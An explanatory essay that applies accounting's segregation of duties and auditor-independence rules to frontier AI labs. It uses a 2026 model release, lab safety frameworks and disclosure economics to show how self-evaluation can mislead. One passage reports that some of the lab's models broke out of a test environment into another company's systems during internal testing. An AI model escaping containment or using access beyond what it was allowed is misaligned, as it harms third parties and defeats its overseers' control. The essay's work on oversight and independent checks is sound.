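# Segregation of duties and AI labs that train, evaluate, report on and release their own systems

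## What is segregation of duties?

Segregation of duties is a rule of internal control, the procedures an organisation uses to keep its operations and reports in order and to comply with the law. The same person may not authorise a transaction, carry it out, hold the assets involved and keep the record. Someone who did all four could make a mistake or commit fraud and then produce paperwork that hides it. Accountants developed the rule for cash, stock and invoices, but the same reasoning applies to any work whose results other people have to take on trust. That includes the work of a frontier AI lab, a company that develops AI models at or near the most capable level, when it trains a model, holds it, reports on its dangers and decides on its release.

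The US federal government's reference text is *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), which officials call the Green Book. Its publisher, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), audits federal agencies for Congress. The book has 17 principles, and segregation of duties comes under the tenth, which covers "control activities", the actions managers take to reduce particular risks to an acceptable level. GAO adapted the principles from a 2013 framework by the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a private body that US accounting and auditing associations sponsor.

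A 1982 law requires executive agencies to set up their controls in line with GAO's standards. In a March 2026 circular, the White House budget office, OMB, told agencies that GAO's views do not bind the executive branch (OMB, 2026). But OMB kept the same 17 principles and still lists segregation of duties as a control.

### The four roles and the independent check

Authorisation is the power to approve an act, such as taking on a supplier or granting a loan. Execution is carrying out the act, custody is holding the assets, and recording is documenting what happened.

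Guidance differs on which duties to separate. GAO separates authorising transactions, processing and recording them, reviewing them, and handling the related assets, though a shorter version a few pages later names only authority, custody and accounting. COSO lists recording, authorising, approving and handling the asset. Neither list clearly separates doing the work from recording it. *Separation of duties*, a field manual from the aid organisation CARE, does include an instruction to keep operational responsibility apart from record keeping. That separation matters most when the person doing the work has a stake in how it looks, as with the trader at Barings Bank who also ran the office that settled his trades.

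Accountants call two duties incompatible when one person should not hold both. In an ordinary workplace policy, Iowa State University's *Segregation of Duties*, the test is whether one person could initiate, approve and review the same action.

Segregation of duties also includes an independent check, in which someone who performed none of the four roles compares the record with reality. In GAO's version, managers periodically count the cash, securities or equipment and compare the count with the books. GAO also applies segregation of duties to computer systems, and suggests having different people design a new system, test it and put it into use.

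### A purchasing clerk with every role

A clerk who buys supplies for a hospital might approve suppliers, receive the goods, pay the invoices and keep the ledger. She could then approve a company she secretly owns, sign a delivery slip for 100 boxes of gloves that never came, pay the company $9,000 and enter 100 boxes in the ledger. Anyone checking the file would find an approved supplier, a slip, an invoice and a ledger entry that all agree, because one person controlled them all.

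An honest mistake gets through in the same way. A genuine supplier delivers 80 boxes instead of 100. The clerk, in a hurry, copies the figure from the order onto the slip, pays for 100 and records 100. Nobody else has a figure that would show the error.

Now move one role at a time to a colleague and leave her the other three.

If a manager has to approve suppliers and the clerk proposes her own company, the manager may look up its address and find that it is the clerk's. The manager may also notice an honest mistake, such as a supplier whose licence has lapsed. Approving suppliers doesn't stop the clerk from taking home gloves that a real supplier delivered.

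When a storekeeper receives the goods, the clerk's ledger entry for the invented delivery conflicts with the storekeeper's file, which has no slip for it. Comparing the slip with the invoice also reveals the short delivery, because the slip lists 80 boxes and the invoice lists 100.

Moving payment to a cashier deals with a different group of frauds. A clerk who controls payment can pay a real invoice twice and keep the refund, or replace the supplier's bank details with her own. A cashier can block both by paying each invoice only once, after checking it against the order and the slip, and only to the account on file. The cashier also has a good chance of catching $9,000 mistyped as $90,000.

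If a bookkeeper keeps the ledger, the clerk can't use it to hide a theft. Suppose she steals twenty boxes of gloves. She could have written them off as damaged when she kept the ledger herself, but now it still shows twenty more boxes than are on the shelf. The bookkeeper may also notice gloves that the clerk charged to the wrong ward.

In each case the division creates a discrepancy, but someone still has to look for it. Even when four different people hold the four roles, the records can agree with each other and still be wrong. If the storekeeper miscounts 80 boxes as 100, the slip, the payment and the ledger will all show the same wrong figure. An auditor who had no part in the purchase can find the error by counting the boxes in the storeroom. This is the only step in the example that checks the records against the actual stock, since the others only compare documents.

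Dividing roles inside an organisation does little to stop an employee from colluding with someone outside it. The clerk can steer orders to a genuine, approved supplier that overcharges the hospital and gives her a share. The goods arrive, the count is right and the ledger is accurate, so nearly all of these checks would miss the fraud. Such schemes are apparently common. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body of fraud investigators, collects its members' cases every two years. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) found corruption, the category that includes kickbacks, in 83% of 117 cases from purchasing departments, against 45% of all cases.

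COSO gives the example of a manager who authorises credit sales, keeps the record of what customers owe and handles their payments. That manager could invent a sale and escape notice. COSO adds that dividing these duties also reduces mistakes, since a second person who performs or reviews part of the work may find them. Catching mistakes matters even in an office where everyone is honest, as the clerk's short delivery shows, and a rule aimed only at thieves would be hard to justify there.

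### How much protection a second person adds

Suppose 2% of staff would cheat if they could, and that once the work is divided, a fraud succeeds only if everyone involved goes along with it. The 2% figure is invented, and only the comparisons matter.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Risk of fraud |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk holds every role | 0.02 | 2% |
| Clerk and bookkeeper, fully independent | 0.02 × 0.02 | 0.04% |
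| Clerk and a bookkeeper who goes along a quarter of the time | 0.02 × 0.25 | 0.5% |
| Clerk and two colleagues, each of whom goes along a quarter of the time | 0.02 × 0.25 × 0.25 | 0.125% |
| Clerk who can pick a willing partner from ten independent colleagues | 0.02 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰) | 0.37% |

In general, the risk with two people is *p* × *q*, where *p* is the chance that the clerk would cheat and *q* is the chance that the bookkeeper goes along if the clerk is cheating. If the two are fully independent, a dishonest clerk is no more likely than an honest one to have a dishonest bookkeeper, and *q* is no higher than *p*. If *q* is 1, dividing the duties does not reduce the risk.

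Independent colleagues cut the risk fiftyfold, but a bookkeeper who goes along a quarter of the time cuts it only fourfold. Adding people is a poor remedy. With three people, two of them that pliable, the risk is about three times as high as with two independent people, and it takes a fourth person (0.03%) to do better than the independent pair. In the last row of the table, every colleague is as honest as in the second row, but the clerk knows them well and chooses who will check her work. That choice alone raises the risk about ninefold.

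Bribery is only one reason *q* might be above zero. A bookkeeper who signs a quarter of the papers unread, or who is too afraid or too fond of the clerk to question them that often, produces the same 0.5%. The calculation also works for honest error. If the clerk gets 2% of invoices wrong and the reviewer misses a quarter of the mistakes, 0.5% of invoices go through with a mistake. If both of them learned the same wrong procedure from the same handbook, the reviewer will miss nearly all of the mistakes. So the protection depends on the two people having independent interests and independent judgement, and an organisation can have one without the other.

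The fraud examiners' data cannot be used to estimate *q* in real workplaces. Of the 2,402 cases, which investigators examined between January 2024 and September 2025, 49% involved two or more people, but this is a share of detected frauds, not the chance that a colleague would go along with one. If an organisation divided every duty perfectly, all of its frauds would involve collusion, however honest its staff. Many of the accomplices were also vendors or customers rather than colleagues. The data do show that collusion is common and is associated with larger losses. The median loss was $55,000 with one perpetrator, $125,000 with two and $324,000 with three or more. ACFE attributes this partly to the greater ability of several people to get around controls. Large schemes may also need more people.

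### Where the rule fails, and what can replace it

Collusion is one limit of segregation, as GAO and COSO both acknowledge. Another is override, in which a senior manager orders subordinates to skip a control or bypasses it personally. COSO describes override as a common means of committing fraud. Segregation helps somewhat because the manager needs other people's cooperation, but those people often depend on the manager for their pay and promotion, so *q* in the calculation above is high.

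When ACFE asked investigators for the main weakness behind each fraud, 33% named a lack of controls and 19% named the override of existing controls. Owners and executives committed only 16% of the frauds, but they caused a median loss of $475,000, compared with $50,000 for ordinary employees. Their schemes also ran for a median of 23 months, compared with 8. Executives have access to larger sums too, so override cannot explain the whole gap. Still, segregation of duties is probably weakest at the top of an organisation, where one person has authority over everyone whose duties are separated.

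A small organisation with three office workers cannot staff four separate roles and an independent check. For these cases, GAO and COSO both allow alternatives, which auditors usually call compensating controls. GAO suggests extra levels of review, inspection of randomly chosen transactions with their supporting documents, periodic counts of assets, and checks on supervisors' reconciliations. COSO gives the example of a salesperson who needs access to the product price file. Staff with no connection to sales can periodically review which prices the salesperson changed and why.

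Organizations may leave duties undivided for reasons other than small size. GAO's wording covers "limited personnel or other factors", and COSO mentions cost and feasibility. Managers who cannot divide the roles must still put a substitute control in place, and under GAO's standards cost alone does not excuse an agency from having controls.

The organisations that most need substitutes often lack them. Among the fraud examiners' cases, 16% of victims with fewer than 100 employees carried out surprise audits, compared with 52% of larger ones, and 38% had an internal audit department, compared with 92% of the larger ones. The small organisations had a median loss of $126,000, which was about the same as that of the very largest and presumably much harder for them to absorb.

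Compensating controls also tend to act later than segregation of duties. OMB classes segregation as a preventive control, which stops an unwanted event before it happens. It classes audits, inventory counts and reconciliations as detective controls, which find the event afterwards so that someone can correct it. Most of the substitutes on GAO's list are therefore detective. An organisation that relies on them accepts that some errors and frauds will occur, and depends on finding them in time.

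GAO tells managers to consider preventive controls first, partly to avoid what it calls "pay and chase", in which an agency sends out money it should not have sent and then tries, often in vain, to get it back. Where prevention is not possible, GAO wants managers to make detective controls both stronger and faster. Speed matters because a detective control is useful only to the extent that the harm can still be corrected, and the typical fraud in the examiners' data had been running for 12 months when someone noticed it. A hospital loses little by recounting its gloves a week later, but a check afterwards is a weak replacement for a check before an act that nobody can undo, such as publishing a file that thousands of strangers then copy.

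### Conflict of interest and the two kinds of independence

A conflict of interest is a situation in which a party's own gain could bias a judgement that others rely on, whether or not it does. The purchasing clerk's two roles give her a conflict of interest when she approves her own company, even if the company sells excellent gloves at a fair price. People often hear the phrase as an accusation and answer it with evidence of good character, but good character doesn't remove the conflict.

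Segregation of duties has little to do with a person's character. In an example from GAO's *Updating Government Auditing Standards*, an auditor who is enrolled in a federal programme, such as one for small-business loans, should not audit that programme, even though GAO does not suggest that borrowers are dishonest.

US rules for company auditors follow the same approach. In judging whether an accountant is independent of a client, the SEC (2021), the US securities regulator, looks first at whether a relationship or service does any of four things:

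- it gives the accountant and the client a mutual or conflicting interest;
- it puts the accountant in the position of auditing his or her own work (a worry at Enron, whose auditor also sold it consulting);
- it has the accountant acting as the client's manager or employee;
- it makes the accountant an advocate for the client.

All four concern the accountant's relationship to the client. Some of the detailed prohibitions are absolute. For example, an accountant on the audit who directly owns even one share in the client is not independent.

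The SEC requires auditors to be independent "both in fact and in appearance". An auditor is independent in fact if they can judge impartially, and independent in appearance if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that they can. Avoiding the relationships and services that the SEC specifically prohibits is not enough. Munter (2022), then the SEC's acting chief accountant, warned firms against treating the list of prohibitions as a checklist, because the general standard also applies to relationships that aren't on it.

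An accountant can be impartial without appearing independent, or the reverse. The SEC will disqualify an accountant who owns ten shares in a client, even if she is entirely impartial. Another accountant may have no ties to the client and so appear independent, but admire its founder so much that he reads every doubtful figure favorably. The case for disqualifying only the first, though it can seem unfair, is that investors cannot inspect anyone's state of mind, but they can find out who owns shares, who pays whom and who is checking their own work.

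## Which of these roles does an AI lab hold over its own model?

A frontier lab holds all four roles over its own model, although outside groups do some of the testing. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and published an unusual amount about the weeks before the release, which makes the model a useful one to follow from start to finish.

### One model from training run to release

OpenAI held the execution role. It filtered the training data and trained Astra with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns high scores on practice tasks. For the first time, it also gave other AI models a significant part in supervising the training, according to Axios in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI also decided when training should stop and start. In July 2026, after some of its models had broken out of a test environment and into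 the systems of another company, Hugging Face, it paused part of Astra's training for two weeks. It held back a larger run, meant for later versions of Astra, until 28 August. By then the training environment met new security requirements (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026), which OpenAI had written itself.

OpenAI also has custody of Astra's checkpoints, the saved versions of the model from different points in its training, and has strengthened their security with encryption and tighter access controls. It also holds logs of the model's actions and written reasoning, and much of the test data. A few biology tests use outside material. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, developed one, and an academic researcher supplied unpublished laboratory results for another.

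The record is mostly OpenAI's work as well. A system card is the document in which a lab reports its evaluations of a model, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers dozens of tests, most of which the company ran on its own. It gave early versions of Astra to SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and had Irregular, a security company, test the model's hacking skills. OpenAI summarized both organizations' findings in the card. The company also kept editing the card after the release. In September it corrected Astra's scores on a health test that it had misconfigured, and removed a chart that it thought confusing. It listed these changes at the top of the card.

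Authorisation came in two stages. Before staff could use Astra widely as a coding agent, the model had to pass new tests of its behaviour and complete a period of restricted use. Labs have not always treated this internal stage as a release. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said in September that models inside the labs "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*).

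The second stage was the public release. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, announced that the company could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in Astra. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the rating and judged its safeguards good enough for release. OpenAI's leadership made the decision after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel. The company released Astra on 3 September.

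### Where the match with bookkeeping is loose

The hospital's auditor could settle an argument about gloves by counting them, but no independent count can check a claim that a model cannot do something. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, Astra had to predict how small changes to a protein would affect its function. It scored 0.40, below OpenAI's threshold of 0.60, which would suggest a dangerous level of skill. The low score is some evidence that Astra lacks the skill, but poor instructions or too little time could also have caused it.

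Time made a large difference in another of OpenAI's tests, in which Astra had to break into a widely used web browser. Astra took 29 hours to produce its first working attack, on a version of the browser without some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release. Testers who stopped after 24 hours would have truthfully reported that Astra had not produced a working attack.

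It is much easier to confirm that a model can do something dangerous than that it can't, since anyone with the attack code and the same browser can see whether the attack works. This makes self-reporting awkward, because the claims a lab would most like to make, about what its model can't do, are also the hardest for others to check.

The labs admit that judgement plays a large part in their assessments. Google DeepMind writes in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but it conceded in the update log of its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026) that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

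Whoever keeps the record at a lab has more discretion than a bookkeeper, who can check whether a delivery slip matches an invoice without choosing a pass mark. OpenAI set its pass mark of 0.60 after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it describes the figure as preliminary. It also chose the test and how much effort to put into drawing out the model's abilities.

Custody of a model also differs from custody of physical goods. A thief can copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, and leave the original in place, so an inventory count would not reveal the theft. The evidence would be in the access logs, which the lab also keeps.

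Unlike a hospital manager, who approves a purchase before the hospital pays for it, a lab decides whether to release a model after paying to train it. Refusing at that point means delaying or giving up the return on a very large investment.

### Who decides at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Each of the three labs has published a safety framework, a set of rules on which test results call for which safeguards. The quoted phrases in the last row come from *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), which compares how the labs describe their use of outside evaluators.

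| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.3 (May 2026) | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) |
| Who evaluates | Mostly its own staff | Its own staff and some outsiders | Its own staff and some outsiders |
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts; outside reviewers for some risk reports | Legal, compliance and safety reviewers |
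| Who decides | OpenAI's leadership | Management; in special cases the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |
| Oversight body | Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Unnamed "corporate governance bodies", which review changes to the framework |
| Use of outside evaluators | "when available and feasible" | "as appropriate" | "as appropriate" |

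Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. The committee gained firmer powers in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation under a nonprofit parent. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change on conditions, one of which was that the nonprofit's committee could require safety measures, including stopping a release.

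OpenAI's framework had no specific safeguards for models at the Critical level, and the company was supposed to add them before any model reached that level. It rated Astra Critical without having done so, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposed the restructuring. In August, OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework, as eWeek reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The company was deciding what a Critical model required while getting one ready to sell.

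The group also objects to a second framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to show how it complies with California and EU law. There, OpenAI says only that it may seek outside input. The difference matters because California can penalise the company for breaking this second framework. OpenAI (2026) replies that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law.

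Up to version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a designated member of staff, the "Responsible Scaling Officer", decided whether a model was safe enough to deploy. In February 2026, Anthropic reorganised the policy around risk reports, which are written arguments about how much danger its models pose. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a section on external review of these reports. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve if Anthropic goes ahead partly because its model would add little to the risk that other companies' models already pose. Anthropic designed the trust as a body of people who hold no shares in the company and help choose its directors.

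In April 2026 Anthropic also gave the trust the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the choice of reviewers. This is probably the most useful clause for keeping roles apart in any of the three frameworks. In the earlier example, letting the purchasing clerk choose who checked her work raised the risk of fraud about ninefold, even though her colleagues were no less honest. Anthropic's management still proposes the reviewers, but it can't appoint them without the trust's approval.

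Google DeepMind gives the least detail. Its framework explains at length how the company measures dangerous capabilities, but the section on governance is a single paragraph that names no committee or role. A newsletter commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, described that section as "thin" and the framework as reliant on internal judgement. Google DeepMind may have strong procedures that it does not publish, but an outsider can't tell who accepted the risk of a particular model or whether that person was also responsible for a launch.

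All three phrases about outside evaluators let the lab decide whether an independent check is appropriate or feasible, much as if a hospital let its purchasing clerk decide when an audit was appropriate.

The labs also write and amend the rules by which they judge themselves. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and found that it had finished a round of tests three days after the required three-month interval. Its next policy extended the interval to six months. Anthropic disclosed the lapse voluntarily and gave a sensible reason for the change, that rushing makes tests worse. But the company that missed the deadline also had the power to extend it, and few organisations would give an employee that power.

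### What the people in these roles stand to gain

Frontier labs pay many of their staff partly in shares. In October 2025, Reuters reported that current and former OpenAI employees had sold about $6.6 billion of stock at a $500 billion valuation. So the people who train a model, test it, write its system card and approve its release can all own shares in the company whose value depends on the model.

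Anthropic is now publicly traded, so the market values this interest daily. The company went public on 19 November 2026, selling 980 million shares at $83 each, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). The shares closed 17% higher that day, so a hypothetical evaluator with 20,000 shares would have gained about $280,000. Owning one share would disqualify an outside auditor, but an evaluator at a lab may own thousands while testing its main product.

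Such an evaluator is more likely to face a decision about whether to spend another week on a test, when the launch date is close and the model has so far passed, than one about whether to fake a result. Astra's 29-hour browser attack suggests how much can depend on that decision.

Shares also give staff some reason to be careful. A disastrous release would bring lawsuits, lost customers and a lower share price, and people who expect to hold their shares for years should want to avoid one. But this incentive covers only the harm that comes back to the company. If a model helped someone attack a power grid, most of the losses would fall on people outside the company.

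Competition has the opposite effect, and Google DeepMind's framework allows for it. When deciding whether a release's remaining risk is acceptable, the company may consider what rival models can already do. If those models are equally capable and have few protections, it can count the added risk of its own release as low. This reasoning is fair for a single release, but if every lab uses it, the least careful lab sets the standard for the rest. Anthropic allows similar reasoning, but its board and trust must approve its use.

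The people who oversee a lab can have a stake in it too. OpenAI's nonprofit parent, whose committee can stop a release, holds shares worth close to $200 billion in the business, according to Not For Private Gain. Two new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers. The restructuring agreements require directors to set aside shareholders' financial interests when deciding on safety and security. The directors may well do so, but outsiders can't check, because the requirement concerns their motives.

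### The three lines model

Large companies have a standard way of organising checks on themselves, described in *The IIA's Three Lines Model* (2020) by the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body. The first line is operating staff, who manage the risks of their own work. The second is specialists in risk and compliance, who advise the operating staff, monitor them and challenge their decisions. The third is internal auditors, who examine whether the other two are doing their jobs and report to the board so that managers cannot suppress what the auditors find.

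In a bank, a loan officer judges whether a customer can repay, a risk department sets lending limits and watches for breaches, and internal auditors check a sample of loans to see whether the other two followed the rules. Only the auditors come close to being an independent check. This arrangement divides responsibility for a risk, while segregation of duties divides the steps of a transaction, so a company can have one without the other.

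Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, proposed in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023) that AI companies adopt the arrangement, with research and product teams managing the risks of the models they build, specialist risk and compliance teams challenging them, and internal auditors assessing the whole system for the board. He argued that this would expose risks that each team assumed another was handling and give the board information that had not passed through the managers it supervises.

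Schuett made the case for the auditors in more detail in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023). Auditors could find safety procedures that exist only on paper, and employees could raise concerns with them in confidence. He also warned that audits slow work down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that auditors who don't understand the technology will miss important problems.

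The labs already have parts of this structure. OpenAI's training teams resemble the first line, and its Safety Advisory Group performs some of the second line's functions. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a position similar to a board audit committee's, but there is no public evidence that it has its own auditors. Google DeepMind lists legal, compliance and safety reviews in its governance section, but not internal audit.

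### The case for dividing the work inside the company

Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, consider two difficulties. Companies have a conflict of interest when they assess their own models, and good evaluations require information and skill. Much of that information and skill is inside the labs. For example, one of OpenAI's tests for Astra used 41 real bugs from the company's own research experiments that had each taken its researchers hours or days to fix. An outsider could not have written that test without OpenAI's files.

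Employees can also see more than outside evaluators, most of whom have tested models through the same sort of remote connection that customers use. Charnock and colleagues report that even the two groups OpenAI let into its offices to investigate the July incident could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

In-house evaluation is also faster. On 7 August, OpenAI made an announcement about Astra's hacking ability based on evaluations from the previous few days, having reached its conclusion only the night before. An outside evaluator who first had to negotiate access would have struggled to work that quickly.

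The best evidence that internal testers can do the job is a result that went against OpenAI's interest. Irregular saw no successful attacks by Astra on fully hardened targets. OpenAI's own experts used different targets and let up to 64 copies of the model work together, and they saw it break into a hardened browser and operating system. OpenAI then gave Astra its most serious rating for hacking ability, which obliged the company to add safeguards and limit access.

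The teams that build a model and the teams that test it answer to the same chief executive, who can set both teams' budgets, choose their managers and decide whether the launch date moves. People who share an employer, a bonus and a deadline are likely to go along with each other fairly often, even without any dishonesty, and when they do, the testers' check adds little. Internal auditors are better placed because they report to the board, although they too work for the company and depend on managers for access.

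The chief executive can decide whether a safety team exists. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. The team assessed catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Whichever account is right, a team that management can dissolve or reassign is in a weak position to tell management to wait.

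### The October 2026 dismissals

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation found they had broken policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

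The three dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator. He replied that talking to METR was his job. He had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two groups that investigated the July incident, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In a letter, the three also said they feared that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

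The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A lab has good reasons to control sensitive information, since a leak could expose customers or help someone steal a model. A researcher can care about safety and still break a reasonable rule. A company could also enforce a real rule more strictly against people it finds troublesome.

In this episode the same employer, OpenAI, wrote the information policy, decided that the researchers had broken it and chose the penalty. Even if each decision was right, colleagues who cannot see the evidence may conclude that speaking openly to outsiders is risky, and so object less often. An internal auditor who reported to the board could have reviewed the case before the dismissals. Anthropic has a policy against retaliation for reporting breaches of its safety rules, and it expanded its reporting channels in 2026. These measures should help, although Anthropic,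 like OpenAI, applies its policy to itself.

### The Safety and Security Committee and the July incident

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is not meant to be able to overrule the company's Safety and Security Committee. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for more data had held up others. He said there had been no pushback. No one has published which models these were or what worried the committee.

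Not For Private Gain questions whether the committee could have done much about the July incident. The committee's members are part-time, and the group found no sign that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The restructuring agreements required a second nonprofit-only director within a year of the change, and OpenAI had not named one by September 2026.

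The group's most pointed question is what the committee knew. On 27 June, more than three weeks before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the test in question and advised that stopping it "was not required". Whether anyone told the committee is not public. The group is a long-standing critic and acknowledges that much of the relevant information is private, so its case rests mainly on a lack of public evidence.

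OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee its investigation of the incident, but that doesn't answer the question about June. If nobody told the committee, its power to halt a release was of little use, because the models did the damage during an internal test, before any release.

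## How can a truthful self-report still mislead?

A lab can mislead readers without writing anything false. It decides which tests to run, which results to publish, which checkpoint to submit and how hard to try to elicit dangerous abilities. If the lab wants to release the system, it can make each of these decisions in a way that favours a reassuring result, sometimes without the staff noticing. Economists have studied similar choices by prosecutors, salesmen and company managers, and much of their work also applies to AI labs.

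### Choosing the test

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that a prosecutor who must report every finding honestly can still get more convictions from a rational judge by choosing what to investigate. The paper's numerical example applies equally well to a lab that wants to release a system and an approver who decides whether it can.

Suppose everyone knows that 30 out of every 100 new models are safe and 70 are unsafe. The approver releases a model if it is at least 50% likely to be safe, while the lab wants every model released. The lab picks the test and reports the result truthfully, and the approver knows exactly how reliable the test is.

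- Without a test, each model has a 30% chance of being safe, so the approver refuses all 100.
- If the test always reveals the truth, the 30 safe models pass and the approver releases them.
- If every safe model passes but so do 3/7 of the unsafe ones, 30 safe and 30 unsafe models pass. A model that passes is then 50% likely to be safe, which is just enough, and the approver releases all 60.

With the lenient test, the lab releases twice as many models, and half of them are unsafe. The approver knows this but still has no reason to refuse a model that passed.

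The fraction 3/7 comes from Bayes's rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. If a share *x* of unsafe models pass, then

P(safe | pass) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*x*).

The lab wants *x* to be as large as possible while this stays at 0.5 or more. That requires 0.7*x* ≤ 0.3, so *x* can be at most 3/7. The lab has no reason to let a safe model fail, because each safe model that passes allows an unsafe one to pass too.

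The lenient test does not help the approver make more correct decisions. Without any test, the approver could refuse all 100 models and be right about the 70 unsafe ones. With the lenient test, it is right about the 30 safe models it releases and the 40 unsafe ones it refuses, which is also 70. The fully revealing test would have made it right about all 100.

A stricter approver leaves the lab much less room:

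| Probability of safety the approver requires | Unsafe models the test can let through | Models released | Unsafe share of released models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 43% | 60% | 50% |
| 75% | 14% | 40% | 25% |
| 90% | 5% | 33% | 10% |
| 99% | 0.4% | 30% | 1% |

So the example depends heavily on an approver who will accept 50% odds. That standard would be far too low for a model that could help someone attack a power grid.

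It also depends on the approver knowing how often unsafe models pass, and real approvers probably know less about this than the example assumes. If the approver believes that 3/7 of unsafe models pass when the true share is 6/7, it releases all 90 models that pass, and 60 of them are unsafe. It makes the right decision for only 40 models, far fewer than if it had ignored the test. For most AI evaluations, nobody can look up the equivalent error rate, and the labs don't know it either. They therefore couldn't tune a test this finely, but they can still tell a demanding test from an easy one.

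In *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, Kamenica (2019) found that it makes no difference if a prosecutor investigates further after seeing a first result, because a plan to run a second test if the first disappoints is equivalent to one larger test that the prosecutor could have chosen at the start. This holds only if the judge knows about the plan. An approver who sees only the second test will overrate it.

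The lab's incentives get worse when people already trust it, because it has more to lose from a demanding test. If 60 of every 100 models were safe, the approver would release all 100 untested, and a fully revealing test would cut releases to 60.

To solve this problem, someone other than the lab has to choose the test and the pass mark, which belong to the recording role. Taking the release decision away from the lab would not solve it, since the approver in the example is already a separate party. Having an outside evaluator choose the test may also fail if the lab can pick from several evaluators whose methods it knows, because the lab can then choose the test by choosing the evaluator.

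### Withholding results

A lab could also run good tests and publish only the flattering results. Under some conditions this gains the lab nothing, because readers assume that any result it doesn't report is bad.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses boxes of apples to explain why buyers assume the worst when a seller is vague. Each box holds up to 100 apples, and the seller may be vague about the number but may not lie. If the seller promises at least six apples on the label, a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven. If there is no label, the buyer concludes that the box is empty.

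Suppose every lab has run the same safety test, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each lab may publish its score or say nothing. If readers assume that a silent lab scored the average of 50, every lab above 50 will publish. The silent labs then average 25, so readers lower their estimate, and the labs between 25 and 50 publish too. The average among the remaining silent labs falls to 12.5, and this process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a lab with a score of zero has no reason to publish.

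Milgrom (1981) reached the same result in *Good News and Bad News* for a salesman facing a very sceptical buyer. He specified that the buyer must be able to verify both the salesman's claims about the product and the statement "I have reported everything I know". Most readers of a system card can't verify that the lab has reported everything it knows, because they have no independent list of the tests it ran.

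*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) models company managers who may or may not have a forecast that would move the share price. Investors who hear nothing cannot tell whether a manager has no forecast or has bad news, so managers with bad news keep quiet.

The same thing happens to the labs if some of them have not run the test. Suppose 25 of 100 labs have no result, and readers know this proportion but not which labs are untested. Readers' estimate for a silent lab now settles at 33 instead of falling to zero. Of the 75 labs that ran the test, the third that scored below 33 stay silent. These 25 labs have an average score of about 17, while the 25 untested labs would have averaged 50. Together the 50 silent labs average 33, so the readers' estimate is correct on average, and neither labs nor readers have a reason to change what they do. But readers give the same estimate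 to a lab that scored 5 and an untested lab that would have scored 60.

More generally, let *p* be the share of labs without a result and *c* the score below which labs stay silent, with scores running from 0 to 1. The cut-off must equal the average of the silent group:

*c* = [*p* × ½ + (1 − *p*) × *c* × *c*/2] / [*p* + (1 − *p*) × *c*],

which gives *c* = √*p* / (1 + √*p*).

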